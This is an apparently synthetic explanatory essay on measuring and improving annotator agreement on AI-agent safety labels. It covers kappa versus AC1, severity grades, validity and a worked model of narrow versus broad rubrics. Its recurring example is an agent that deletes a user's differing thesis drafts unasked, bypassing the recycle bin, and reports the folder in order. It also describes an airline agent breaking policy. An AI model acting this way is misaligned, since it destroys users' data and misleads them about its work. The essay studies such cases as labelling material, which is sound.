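# Effects of rubric detail, annotator expertise and calibration training on safety-label agreement

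## What annotators label and how their agreement is measured

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to open files, run commands, send messages and change database records. To find out whether agents act safely, researchers have people, called annotators, read records of what the agents did and label them. Researchers use these labels to score agents and to check automated judges. If two annotators label the same run differently, any score based on those labels is in doubt, so researchers measure how often annotators agree and look for ways to increase agreement.

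An annotator works from a trajectory, the full record of one agent run: the user's request, the agent's steps and tool calls, and what the environment returned. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a Downloads folder. The agent lists the files, makes subfolders for invoices and photographs, and moves most of the files into them. It then finds three documents named "thesis", "thesis (1)" and "thesis final". It assumes "thesis" and "thesis (1)" are old copies, deletes them with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and reports that the folder is in order. The file listing had shown that all three documents differed in size, so they were not identical, and the user had not mentioned deleting anything.

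*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies cases in which agents that operate a computer cause unintended harm while carrying out ordinary requests. Three annotators read each trajectory, and a majority vote decided its label.

The annotator of the tidying run first decides whether the agent did something unsafe, and this judgment is the safety label. One annotator may consider deleting duplicates part of tidying, while another may think no agent should delete a user's file without asking. A written definition can settle the disagreement. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how computer-use agents plan long tasks, defines a trajectory as unsafe if, among other things, the agent uses a risky tool without the required safeguard or relies on an unverified assumption. On a plain reading, the tidying agent did both.

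Annotators next label the kind of harm. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent trajectories for testing safety evaluators, has separate labels for where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what real-world harm followed. In the case of the deleted drafts, the harm is easy to name as data loss, but the failure is harder to label because the agent both misread the file listing and acted without confirmation. An annotator who must pick one could defend either choice.

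The last judgment is a severity grade, an ordered rating of how bad the action or its consequence was. In *AGENTBOUNDARY*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) had annotators grade the risk of an agent's tool calls from 0 (likely severe risk) to 3 (no risk). An annotator who looks at what the user lost, two superseded drafts, might consider the problem mild, while one who looks at what the same command could have destroyed would give it a much lower, riskier grade.

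A single safety judgment may combine several questions. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, describes an airline agent that cancels a reservation at the customer's request, although the airline's policy forbids it. The conversation ends politely. Im had two annotators judge such episodes separately for whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with policy, and whether its decision to change the data was right. Annotators who could give only one label would have to weigh these questions against each other, and could weigh them differently even if they agreed on all the facts.

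### Three levers, and what disagreement means

There are three common ways to bring annotators closer together.

A rubric is the set of written rules for assigning labels and grades, and rubrics vary in detail. A rubric may be a single question ("Did the agent do anything unsafe?") or a long document with definitions and worked examples (cases shown with their correct label and the reason for it). It may also be a checklist of yes-or-no questions whose answers determine the label. For the tidying run, the questions might be whether the agent deleted user data, whether the user had asked for that, and whether the user could get the data back. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, advise that a rubric document describe each class clearly, with examples and counterexamples, and note that it typically goes through several revisions after trial rounds.

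Expertise is the relevant knowledge annotators have before they read the rubric. A systems administrator will see that the agent's command leaves nothing in the recycle bin, while a lay reader may assume that the files are recoverable. In *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures, James (2026) reports that specialists are often essential in fields such as law because they apply technical concepts consistently. James also warns that a homogeneous group of experts can agree closely while sharing the same blind spots.

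Calibration training teaches annotators to read the rubric the same way. In its main part, the calibration round, they label the same practice cases, compare answers and agree on how to interpret the rules. Adjudication settles a disagreement after independent labelling, either by discussion or by a further judge. Agreement on new cases is informative after calibration, because annotators can still disagree, but not after adjudication, which has already resolved their disagreements.

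In practice, projects combine several measures that could raise agreement. The three annotators in an agreement study for *ATBench* were computer-science graduate students with a background in agent safety, and they worked from the complete definitions and rules. Yang and colleagues gave their annotators a manual, shared training and calibration examples. A high agreement figure from such a project does not show which measure produced it.

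Whether high agreement is the aim depends on what the researchers ask annotators to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one stated standard, from descriptive annotation, in which each gives a personal judgment. A company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive annotation, while a researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive annotation.

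Under a prescriptive scheme, a disagreement means that either an annotator misapplied the rules or the rules were inadequate. Under a descriptive scheme, it may be a difference of opinion that the researcher set out to record, or it may be a slip, and the two are hard to tell apart without a stated correct answer. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets in language processing did not deliberately follow either scheme, and so captured neither a spread of views nor one consistent view. They also showed, in an experiment on hate speech, that detailed guidelines can bring annotators to one standard. But no rubric covers every case, so annotators use their own judgment for the rest.

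Labels for agent safety usually have a prescriptive purpose, since someone has to decide whether the agent passed. Agreement is therefore worth pursuing, but a label can only be as good as the standard annotators apply.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases to which annotators gave the same label. Take N trajectories and two annotators, A and B. Let a be the number that both called unsafe, d the number that both called safe, b the number that only A called unsafe, and c the number that only B called unsafe. Raw agreement is then

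Po = (a + d) / N

Two annotators who labelled without reading anything would still coincide some of the time, and if both nearly always answered "safe" they would coincide nearly always. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It begins with the agreement to expect if A and B labelled independently of each other but each kept the same overall share of "unsafe" labels:

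Pe = (a + b)/N × (a + c)/N + (c + d)/N × (b + d)/N

Kappa is the agreement above that level, as a fraction of the most that could lie above it:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. Menzner and Leidner stress that nobody observes Pe, the agreement expected by chance. It is derived from an assumption about how annotators would distribute their labels if they agreed only by chance, and other coefficients use different assumptions.

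Several measures related to kappa recur in this literature. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators and computes expected agreement from their pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows missing labels and lets the researcher set the distance between any two labels. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near agreement on an ordered scale. Gwet's AC1 uses the kappa formula but replaces Pe with 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of cases labeled unsafe, averaged over the two annotators.

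Here are two sets of 100 trajectories with the same raw agreement.

| | Unsafe cases rare | Unsafe cases common |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators say unsafe | 5 | 45 |
| Both say safe | 85 | 45 |
| Only A says unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement, Pe | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

If two annotators agree on 90 of 100 cases, kappa depends on how many cases they call unsafe. When unsafe cases are rare and each annotator calls 10 of the 100 unsafe, chance agreement (Pe) is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. When unsafe cases are common and each annotator calls half of the 100 unsafe, Pe is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. AC1 calculates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of cases called unsafe. This is 0.18 when unsafe cases are rare,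 so AC1 is 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88, and 0.50 when they are common, so AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa.

The low kappa in the rare set reflects real disagreement about which trajectories to flag. At least one annotator flagged 15 trajectories in that set, but both flagged only 5 of them. In the common set, at least one flagged 55 and both flagged 45. Nearly all the agreement in the rare set is on trajectories that neither annotator flagged.

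A long list of harm types has a similar effect. If annotators can tick any of thirty types and most have nothing to do with deleted files, the types they all leave blank raise raw agreement without making anyone more reliable on the disputed types. Menzner and Leidner acknowledge that shared blanks can carry information, as when an aircraft engineer checks a list of possible defects and finds none, provided that the annotator considered each item.

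### Which coefficient, and which comparisons

AC1 is popular because kappa can look absurdly low when raters agree on most cases. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues had pairs of clinicians diagnose personality disorders. One pair agreed about antisocial personality disorder in 17 of 19 patients, with a kappa of 0.44 and an AC1 of 0.87. Another pair agreed about dependent personality disorder in 9 of 10 patients, but because one clinician had found a single case and the other none, kappa was 0, while AC1 was 0.89. Wongpakaran and colleagues, who included Kilem Gwet, the deviser of AC1, concluded that AC1 is the better measure.

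The kappa of 0 arises because one annotator gave every case the same label, which always makes observed and expected agreement equal, however often the two annotators agree. The same thing happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, in subsets where one annotator used only the dominant label. A zero of this kind means that the sample had too few cases of the rare label to judge whether the annotators were careless.

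AC1 does not solve this problem, though. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2q(1 − q), which AC1 uses as chance agreement, is the *disagreement* expected from two independent annotators with the same label shares. As one label becomes rarer, this term shrinks, and at a fixed raw agreement AC1 rises while kappa falls. Two annotators who each independently flag 10% of trajectories would agree on 82% of them and have an AC1 of 0.78. Vach and Gerke also consider two raters who each give the same label to 90% of cases and disagree as often as those shares allow. Kappa is then −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

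This objection seems decisive against using AC1 as the main measure for rare harms. AC1 can still be reported alongside kappa, but not on the same verbal scale. Researchers often describe kappas using Landis and Koch's terms, by which 0.44 is "moderate" and 0.88 is "almost perfect". Both values come from the same 100 trajectories in the table. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, and reporting raw agreement and the share of each label with it.

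Kappas from datasets with different shares of unsafe cases are therefore not directly comparable. Two annotators who each correctly label 90% of unsafe trajectories and 90% of safe ones, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on about 82% of cases whatever the share of unsafe ones. But their kappa will be about 0.64 on a dataset that is half unsafe and about 0.39 on one that is 10% unsafe. A reader comparing the two figures might attribute the difference to a better rubric, when it came entirely from the choice of trajectories.

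Comparisons within one dataset are safer, but they can still mislead. Im had the two annotators relabel policy compliance in the same 120 episodes after a meeting to align their criteria. Raw agreement rose from 0.65 to 0.74 and AC1 from 0.32 to 0.60, but kappa barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.31. Both annotators answered "compliant" more often after the meeting, and the published figures imply that the agreement expected by chance rose from about 0.49 to 0.63. Whether the meeting seems to have helped therefore depends on the coefficient used. A cautious reading is that the annotators matched more often, but that the increase was no larger than their more frequent use of "compliant" would produce by chance.

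### Severity grades

Plain kappa treats all disagreements as equal, which suits a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" but not a grade. Annotators who give the tidying agent a 2 and a 1 disagree about how bad the deletion was, while annotators who give it a 3 and a 0 disagree about whether anything went wrong. Weighted kappa accounts for this by giving partial credit for smaller gaps. On a four-point scale with linear weights, a gap of one grade gets two-thirds of full credit, a gap of two gets one-third and a gap of three gets none. Quadratic weights give more credit, with eight-ninths for a gap of one and five-ninths for a gap of two. Krippendorff's alpha can also account for the size of a gap if the researcher defines distance as the squared difference between grades.

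A cruder method is to report exact agreement alongside agreement within one grade, as Yang and colleagues did for trajectories that more than one person had graded. For the risk of tool calls, exact agreement was 91.5% and agreement within one grade was 91.7%, so almost every disagreement was a gap of two grades or more. In the few cases where annotators differed, they seem to have interpreted the events differently rather than disagreed slightly about severity. The scale may also explain some of these gaps, because the item is named for risk but a high number means safety, and anyone who misread its direction could produce gaps this large. For how helpful the agent had been, the figures were 49.6% and 68.2%, so the disagreements included both one-grade gaps and larger ones.

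Agreement within one grade also overstates how well annotators agree. If all four grades were equally common, two people grading at random would land within one grade of each other 62.5% of the time, only 5.7 percentage points below the 68.2%. A one-grade difference can also change the safety label. Yang and colleagues count a score of 2 or more as a pass, so annotators who give a 1 and a 2 agree within one grade, but one rates the trajectory unsafe and the other rates it safe.

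### Reference labels and validity

The measures so far compare annotators with each other, but some studies instead compare each annotator, or an automated judge, with a reference label that researchers treat as correct. Papers sometimes report one kind of measure under the other's name. In its section on inter-annotator agreement, *ATBench* compares each of three annotators with the benchmark's final labels on 50 unsafe trajectories. On average, the annotators matched the reference label for the source of the risk in 85% of cases and for how the agent failed in 67%. These figures don't show how often the annotators matched each other. Two annotators who each match the reference in 43 of 50 cases could agree on all 50 if they make the same seven mistakes, or on as few as 36 if they make different ones.

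*LPS-Bench* reports agreement between its two human annotators separately from the automated judge's agreement with them. The annotators disagreed on 6 of 216 trajectories. The judge matched their shared verdict on 202 of the other 210, or 96%, but this figure covers only cases that were clear enough for the annotators to agree on.

Validity is the degree to which labels capture the harm they are meant to measure. Neither agreement between annotators nor agreement with a reference label establishes validity, because the reference usually comes from the same rubric. Im illustrates this with an automated judge instead of human annotators. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice about the same episode. But in the main experiment, it passed all 11 episodes in which human annotators had confirmed that the agent changed data that policy prohibited it from changing.

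Human annotators can also be consistent without being helpful, and James notes that an oversimplified guideline is enough to produce high agreement. Narrowing here means the loss of validity that occurs when the applied definition of harm leaves out cases that should count. Suppose the rubric for the tidying run defined an unsafe action as one that follows a malicious instruction. Both annotators would mark the run safe, and so would an adjudicator who applied the same rubric. Someone would have to look outside the rubric to find the mistake, for instance by asking the user whether the lost drafts mattered.

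## How agreement can rise while more harm is missed

Suppose two annotators read the record of the agent that deleted "thesis" and "thesis (1)", and one labels it unsafe while the other labels it safe. The second annotator may have missed evidence, such as the differing file sizes or the command bypassing the recycle bin. Both may have seen everything, but the second has a higher threshold and thinks two old drafts are too small a loss to count. Or the second annotator may have a different idea of harm, and not count a deletion as harmful if the agent was honestly trying to tidy up.

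Researchers divide disagreement along similar lines. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish operational failures (annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out wrongly), ambiguous policy wording, and real differences in values. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) list five sources (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity) and argue that problems that look alike in the labels often need different fixes. How much each source contributes also depends on the material being labeled. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites work that found subjectivity to be the main source of disagreement in offensive-language labels. Agent trajectories are longer and more technical than offensive posts, so missed evidence probably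 accounts for more of the disagreement about them.

### What each lever should change

Expertise should help most when annotators disagree because one of them missed evidence, such as the bypassed recycle bin. A checklist should help too, since an annotator who must answer "Could the user get the files back?" has to check whether they are recoverable. Fixing this kind of disagreement nearly always improves validity, because an annotator who overlooked the deletion has not judged it. The exception is a checklist that leads annotators to overlook the same evidence. If all its questions concern deleted files, both annotators may miss an email that the agent sent to the wrong person and agree that no harm occurred.

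Worked examples and calibration rounds mainly change the threshold at which annotators flag harm. If one annotator flags every unconfirmed deletion and the other flags only the loss of important files, they will agree once both adopt the same rule, whichever it is. Validity improves only if the shared threshold is closer to the right one than their separate thresholds were.

A written definition is the most direct way to settle differences over what counts as harm. But as Röttger and colleagues point out, whoever writes a prescriptive guideline has to decide which belief to encode, and may disregard minority views. Experts may already share an idea of harm, and so miss the same harms.

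A rubric writer who clarifies a vague phrase may also be deciding what counts as harm, because it is hard to clarify wording without choosing values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that asks for outputs encouraging "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Any clarification of those words has to favour somebody's understanding of them.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes random disagreement, caused by fatigue or inattention, from systematic disagreement, caused by an ambiguous rubric or an annotator's stable bias. The labels alone do not show which kind is present, but one way to test is to have annotators label the same cases again later. Annotators who contradict their earlier labels were probably careless or undecided, while those who repeat them have a settled reading, which may still be wrong. For example,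 someone who does not know what the delete command does will miss the harm every time.

Researchers can also ask annotators for their reasons, but Oesterling and colleagues consider this costly and unreliable. They instead fit a simple model to each annotator's past labels. The model predicts whether the annotator will label a text "unsafe" based on which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in it. Comparing the models shows where two annotators treat the same content differently. The predictions were more than 80% accurate on labels produced by language models. The method would need to be adapted for agents because it uses only features present in the text. The tidying run is unsafe because the agent did not ask for confirmation, so someone would have to add a concept such as "deletes without asking".

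### A worked model

A small model, whose numbers are all invented, illustrates how a rubric can raise agreement and lower the share of harm that annotators find.

In a hypothetical set of 100 trajectories, 18 contain obvious harm, such as an agent wiping a folder that the user told it to keep. Another 12 contain diffuse harm, which is spread over several steps or depends on context, as in the tidying run. The other 70 are harmless. Two annotators label each trajectory, and their labels are independent given its type, so once the type is known, one annotator's label doesn't help predict the other's.

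Under a vague rubric, each annotator marks obvious harm unsafe with probability 0.90, diffuse harm with probability 0.60 and harmless trajectories with probability 0.10. The expected number that both mark unsafe is

18 × 0.90² + 12 × 0.60² + 70 × 0.10² = 14.6 + 4.3 + 0.7 = 19.6

and the expected number that both mark safe is

18 × 0.10² + 12 × 0.40² + 70 × 0.90² = 0.2 + 1.9 + 56.7 = 58.8

Raw agreement is therefore 0.784. Each annotator marks 16.2 + 7.2 + 7.0 = 30.4 trajectories unsafe, so expected chance agreement is 0.304² + 0.696² = 0.577. Kappa is (0.784 − 0.577) / (1 − 0.577) = 0.49. Each annotator finds 16.2 + 7.2 = 23.4 of the 30 harmful trajectories, or 78%.

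Now suppose the researchers replace the vague rubric with a detailed one. They could write it narrowly, so that it covers the obvious harms and little else, or broadly, with rules and examples for diffuse harm as well. The same steps give these results:

| | Vague | Narrow and detailed | Broad and detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of marking obvious harm unsafe | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Chance of marking diffuse harm unsafe | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
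| Chance of marking a harmless case unsafe | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Raw agreement | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Expected agreement, Pe | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Share of harms each annotator finds | 78% | 61% | 95% |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 87% | 96% |
| Harms that both annotators miss, out of 30 | 2.1 | 10.8 | 0.1 |

Kappa is almost the same under the two detailed rubrics, although annotators using the narrow one miss about two harms in five. If each annotator marks a type of case unsafe with probability p, they disagree on a share 2p(1 − p) of those cases. This share is largest when p is 0.5 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. Annotators disagreed on 48% of the diffuse harms under the vague rubric. They disagreed on 18% under the broad rubric, because they usually recognised the harm, and on 9.5% under the narrow one, because they almost always ignored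 it.

The problem does not show up in overall accuracy either. When the narrow rubric replaces the vague one, each annotator's missed harms rise from 6.6 to 11.8, but false alarms fall from 7.0 to 1.4, so total errors barely change. A team that checked only kappa and accuracy would conclude that the new rubric had made labelling more consistent with no downside.

Adjudication would not help much, because adjudicators see only the cases on which annotators disagreed. Under the vague rubric, at least one annotator flags about 28 of the 30 harms, so an adjudicator has a chance to catch nearly all of them. Under the narrow rubric, both annotators mark about 11 harms safe, so those harms never reach an adjudicator.

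The table's figures for the broad rubric are also optimistic, since rules that cover diffuse harm may well cause more false alarms. If annotators using it still flagged 10% of harmless trajectories, as they did under the vague rubric, kappa would be only 0.66. They would still find 95% of the harms and be 91% accurate. A team choosing between the two detailed rubrics by kappa would then pick the narrow one, which is less accurate and misses far more harm.

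Researchers who label texts face the same temptation. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, write that content analysts usually respond to hard cases by narrowing the instructions, and so risk "buying reliability at the cost of validity". One way of doing this is to count only what a text states outright. In a study of conspiracy theories in readers' comments, very few posts referred to one unambiguously, while the great majority were ambiguous. A rule limited to explicit references would have made coding easier and left out most of what the researchers were looking for. (The evidence that safety rubrics have had this effect comes later.)

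### Reliability as a ceiling

In measurement theory, reliability is the consistency of a measure, and agreement between independent annotators is one estimate of it. The correlation between a score and whatever it should predict cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, a standard result that *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* sets out for questionnaire scores.

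In the model, kappa equals the correlation between the two annotators' labels because both mark the same share of cases unsafe, so the limit is the square root of kappa. Under the vague rubric, the correlation between one annotator's labels and real harm can be at most √0.49 = 0.70, and it is actually 0.68. Both detailed rubrics raise the limit, but only the broad one raises the actual correlation. With the narrow rubric, the limit is 0.92 and the correlation stays at 0.68. With the broad rubric, both are 0.91.

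Methodologists treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient for validity. Artstein and Poesio (2008) note in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

In 1954 the psychologist Jane Loevinger drew attention to a stronger result, which she called the attenuation paradox, that making a test more reliable past a certain point can make it less valid. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) recounts Ledyard Tucker's 1946 explanation. If all the questions on a test are equally difficult and perfectly reliable, every student scores either zero or full marks, so the test can't distinguish a fair student from an excellent one. Questions that agreed less closely would spread the students' scores out.

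The paradox concerns a test's questions rather than the people who mark it, so it applies more directly to checklists than to kappa. Suppose a team grades severity by counting the "yes" answers to ten questions. If all ten are versions of "Did the agent delete data?", the answers will match almost perfectly, and nearly every trajectory will score 0 or 10. Answers to questions about consent, recoverability and whether the agent told the user would match less well, but their total would be a better measure of how bad the incident was. A team that drops questions because their answers don't match the rest may be dropping the ones that detect other kinds of harm. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* warns psychologists about a similar habit of choosing questionnaire items mainly for internal consistency.

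Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, Lord (1954) replied that Loevinger's usual measure of validity was wrong for the purpose. With a correlation that allows for curved relationships, the paradox still occurs but over a smaller range, and Lord thought people greatly exaggerated its extent in real tests. Engelhard reports in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* (1993) that Tucker also accepted the result but advised that it was safer for questions to be too reliable. Few safety rubrics are likely to come close to the perfect consistency in Tucker's example.

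Lord's other objection, that a single validity figure for a whole group averages over very different cases, is more useful here. Lord preferred to ask how well a test discriminates for a particular decision. In the model, the correlation with real harm is 0.68 under both rubrics, but the chance that an annotator flags a diffuse harm falls from 0.60 under the vague rubric to 0.05 under the narrow one. Detecting this drop requires measuring diffuse harm separately.

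### Agreement through unwritten habits

The model assumes that annotators work independently. Calibration can break this assumption if annotators settle doubtful cases among themselves and never write the answers down.

Suppose the two annotators keep the vague rubric but come to share an unwritten interpretation of it so completely that they always give the same label. Each still marks the three types of case unsafe with probabilities 0.90, 0.60 and 0.10. Kappa rises from 0.49 to 1, but each annotator still finds only 78% of the harms. Because they now miss the same harms, the number that both miss rises from 2.1 to 6.6. The square-root ceiling no longer applies, because it requires the annotators' errors to be independent.

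In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff warns that agreement will be "deceptively higher" if researchers choose annotators who know each other well, train them thoroughly without documenting it, or let them discuss the instructions or settle uncertainties by consensus. Researchers need to know whether other people could produce the same labels from the same written instructions, and agreement based on a group's private understanding doesn't show this. Artstein and Poesio extend the warning to experts who have worked together for years, since their agreement may come from knowing what the research is for.

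Riezler (2014), in *On the Problem of Theoretical Terms in Empirical Computational Linguistics*, calls it ironic that experts and intensively trained annotators, who fit Krippendorff's conditions worst, seem to agree most. Riezler also warns of circularity when the same experts label the data and choose the features a model uses to predict the labels, because the model's success then shows only that they applied their tacit knowledge consistently. The same would be true of an automated safety judge if the people who wrote its instructions also labelled its test cases.

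Experienced annotators may use unwritten knowledge to recognise a diffuse harm that nobody has managed to describe in a rule, and a rubric limited to what novices can apply might miss it. But outsiders can't tell from kappa whether annotators agree because of this skill or because they share a blind spot. Krippendorff recommends making any training communicable enough for others to repeat. A team can test this by giving the revised rubric to new annotators who did not attend the discussions. A sharp drop in agreement means the original group was relying on something the rubric left out. If agreement holds, the rubric is reproducible but may still be too narrow.

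### Why low agreement is not the answer

Disagreement is still not a sign of validity. If two annotators give the same trajectory opposite labels and there is a correct answer, one of them is wrong. When kappa is 0.10, the square-root limit keeps the labels' correlation with real harm below about 0.32, however good the definition behind them. Even under the vague rubric in the model, where kappa is 0.49, about 23% of the trajectories that an annotator marks unsafe are harmless, so one such label is not enough reason to fail an agent.

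Baden and colleagues object that some disagreement is valid, because some texts support more than one reading and independent groups of coders would repeatedly split over them. This is a good reason to record the split, but a single "safe" or "unsafe" label that depends on who happened to read the trajectory is still a poor basis for judging that trajectory.

Labels that are unreliable individually can still be useful when combined. Annotators using the vague rubric mark 30.4% of trajectories unsafe, close to the true 30%, because their misses and false alarms happen to balance. Those using the narrow rubric mark 19.6%. Adding annotators also helps when their errors are independent. A majority vote of three raises the share of harms found from 78% to 84% under the vague rubric, but lowers it from 61% to 60% under the narrow one, because annotators who apply the same definition leave out the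 same cases. Real annotators would gain less from voting than the modeled ones do, because most people would miss some diffuse harms even under a vague rubric, and the majority label would then be wrong.

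## Experiments that vary the written instructions

To test a rubric fairly, researchers give comparable annotators different instructions and have them label the same cases. Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave their personal opinions. Another group decided whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech", with a link to detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question with only a short definition of hate speech as a post that is abusive and targets a protected group or its members for belonging to it.

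| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not improve agreement. Annotators who had it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their own opinions, so they were probably still giving opinions. The detailed guidelines raised agreement substantially, and a change in label balance does not explain the increase. If the raw figures are averages over pairs of annotators, they imply that the rarer label made up about 17% of answers under the detailed guidelines and about 20% in the other two groups, so chance agreement was much the same in all three.

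The experiment does not show which part of the guidelines worked, because their length, definitions and rules for particular cases were all introduced together. Annotators with the detailed guidelines were also told that the researchers wanted objective judgments and that they should set their feelings aside, but the control group's prompt, as printed, has no such sentence. This probably matters less than the guidelines, but a cleaner control would have included it. Röttger and colleagues also did not compare the labels with any outside standard of harm, so the experiment does not test validity.

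The gain in agreement also depends on the posts. Röttger and colleagues sampled only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, and they recruited equal numbers of men and women to encourage disagreement. On clearer posts, annotators would have agreed more to begin with, so the guidelines would have raised agreement less. Guidelines may also help less with agent trajectories, where more of the disagreement probably comes from annotators missing evidence.

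Comparisons are much harder to interpret when the cases change along with the instructions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 31 randomly chosen posts, discussed them and refined their guidelines. With the refined guidelines, they disagreed on 120 posts in a set close to the moderation line, 163 in a set of moderated posts and none in a set of safe posts. Because the difficulty of the posts also changed, these counts don't show how much the refined guidelines helped, if at all.

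### Short definitions, precise rules and layout

An earlier experiment also found little benefit from a definition. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, collected German tweets about refugees in early 2016. Six of the researchers labelled the tweets in rotating pairs and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.38, although they all knew the published definitions of hate speech. They then randomly assigned 56 internet users to one of two surveys about the same 20 tweets. Twenty-five saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, while the other 31 saw no definition.

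Participants said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a six-point scale. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for every question in both groups, and the definition did not consistently raise it. The experiment had too few participants and tweets to rule out a modest improvement, but an effect as large as the one from Röttger's detailed guidelines would probably have been detectable.

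The definition did change some answers. Participants who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who did not. They also gave the same answer to the hate-speech and ban questions in all but 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues concluded that people had partly aligned their own opinions with the definition. A simpler possible explanation is that the text was a rule about what Twitter users may not do, so anyone who thought a tweet broke the rule would naturally say that Twitter should ban it. Either way, a definition can shift a group's answers without increasing agreement within the group.

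A likely reason is that short definitions replace one disputed word with another. Someone who is unsure whether a tweet is hateful will often also be unsure whether it is "abusive". A safety rubric that defines an unsafe action as one causing "significant harm without authorisation" would have the same weakness, because annotators could still disagree about which harms are significant and what the user had authorised.

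A short instruction can work better if it gives annotators a test to apply. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, asked crowd workers to mark the words in a film review that supported its known verdict, positive or negative. In four vague versions of the instructions, workers had to mark words or parts that "support" the verdict or are "critical" for predicting it. In a precise version, they had to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the verdict. Three workers labelled each of 100 reviews under each version, and agreement was highest with the precise version.

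The precise rule is only one sentence long, so length alone cannot explain what detailed guidelines achieve. But the result did not carry over to a second set of 100 items, in which workers marked the important words in common-sense questions. Agreement there was already fairly high under other instructions. Chiang and Lee think this may be because the questions were shorter and people share common sense more than taste in films. This suggests that precise rules for safety labels will matter most for harms on which people's intuitions differ.

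The precise rule also led workers to mark fewer words, 21% of those in the reviews compared with 29% to 38% under the vague versions. The words they marked tended to be a subset of those marked by other workers. Nobody knows the correct set of words, so marking fewer may have been an improvement. Still, a team revising a safety rubric should check whether the share of trajectories labelled unsafe falls as agreement rises, and look at the trajectories that annotators no longer flag.

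Even the arrangement of questions on the screen can change labels. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts of a task with one question about hate speech and one about offensive language. All five layouts used the same 3,000 tweets and the same tutorial with definitions and examples. One layout showed both questions on a single screen. Two showed them on consecutive screens, each in a different order. In the other two, annotators answered one question for their whole batch of up to 50 tweets before answering the other.

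Annotators labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when the hate-speech and offensive-language questions appeared on the same screen, and 33.5% when they labelled the whole batch for hate speech before offensive language. The share labelled offensive ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%, again lowest on the shared screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that the shared screen is the most common layout in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. Agreement between the majority hate-speech labels from different layouts was low, with alphas of only 0.48 to 0.60. Part of that disagreement would have occurred anyway, because different people worked on each layout and only three labelled each tweet. The change in the share of hate-speech labels is better evidence that layout affects labelling.

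Safety projects often ask for a safety label, a type of harm and a severity grade together. If annotators of trajectories respond to layout as these annotators did, moving the severity question to another screen could change how many trajectories they label unsafe, even if the rubric stays the same. Researchers who compare two rubrics therefore need to use the same layout for both.

Model annotators may be sensitive to layout too. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, with the definitions held constant. The designs differed in, among other things, whether a model judged hate speech and offensive language together or separately, and whether it received tweets one at a time or in batches of six. As the title indicates, the models were reliable, but their labels depended on the design.

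### Worked examples

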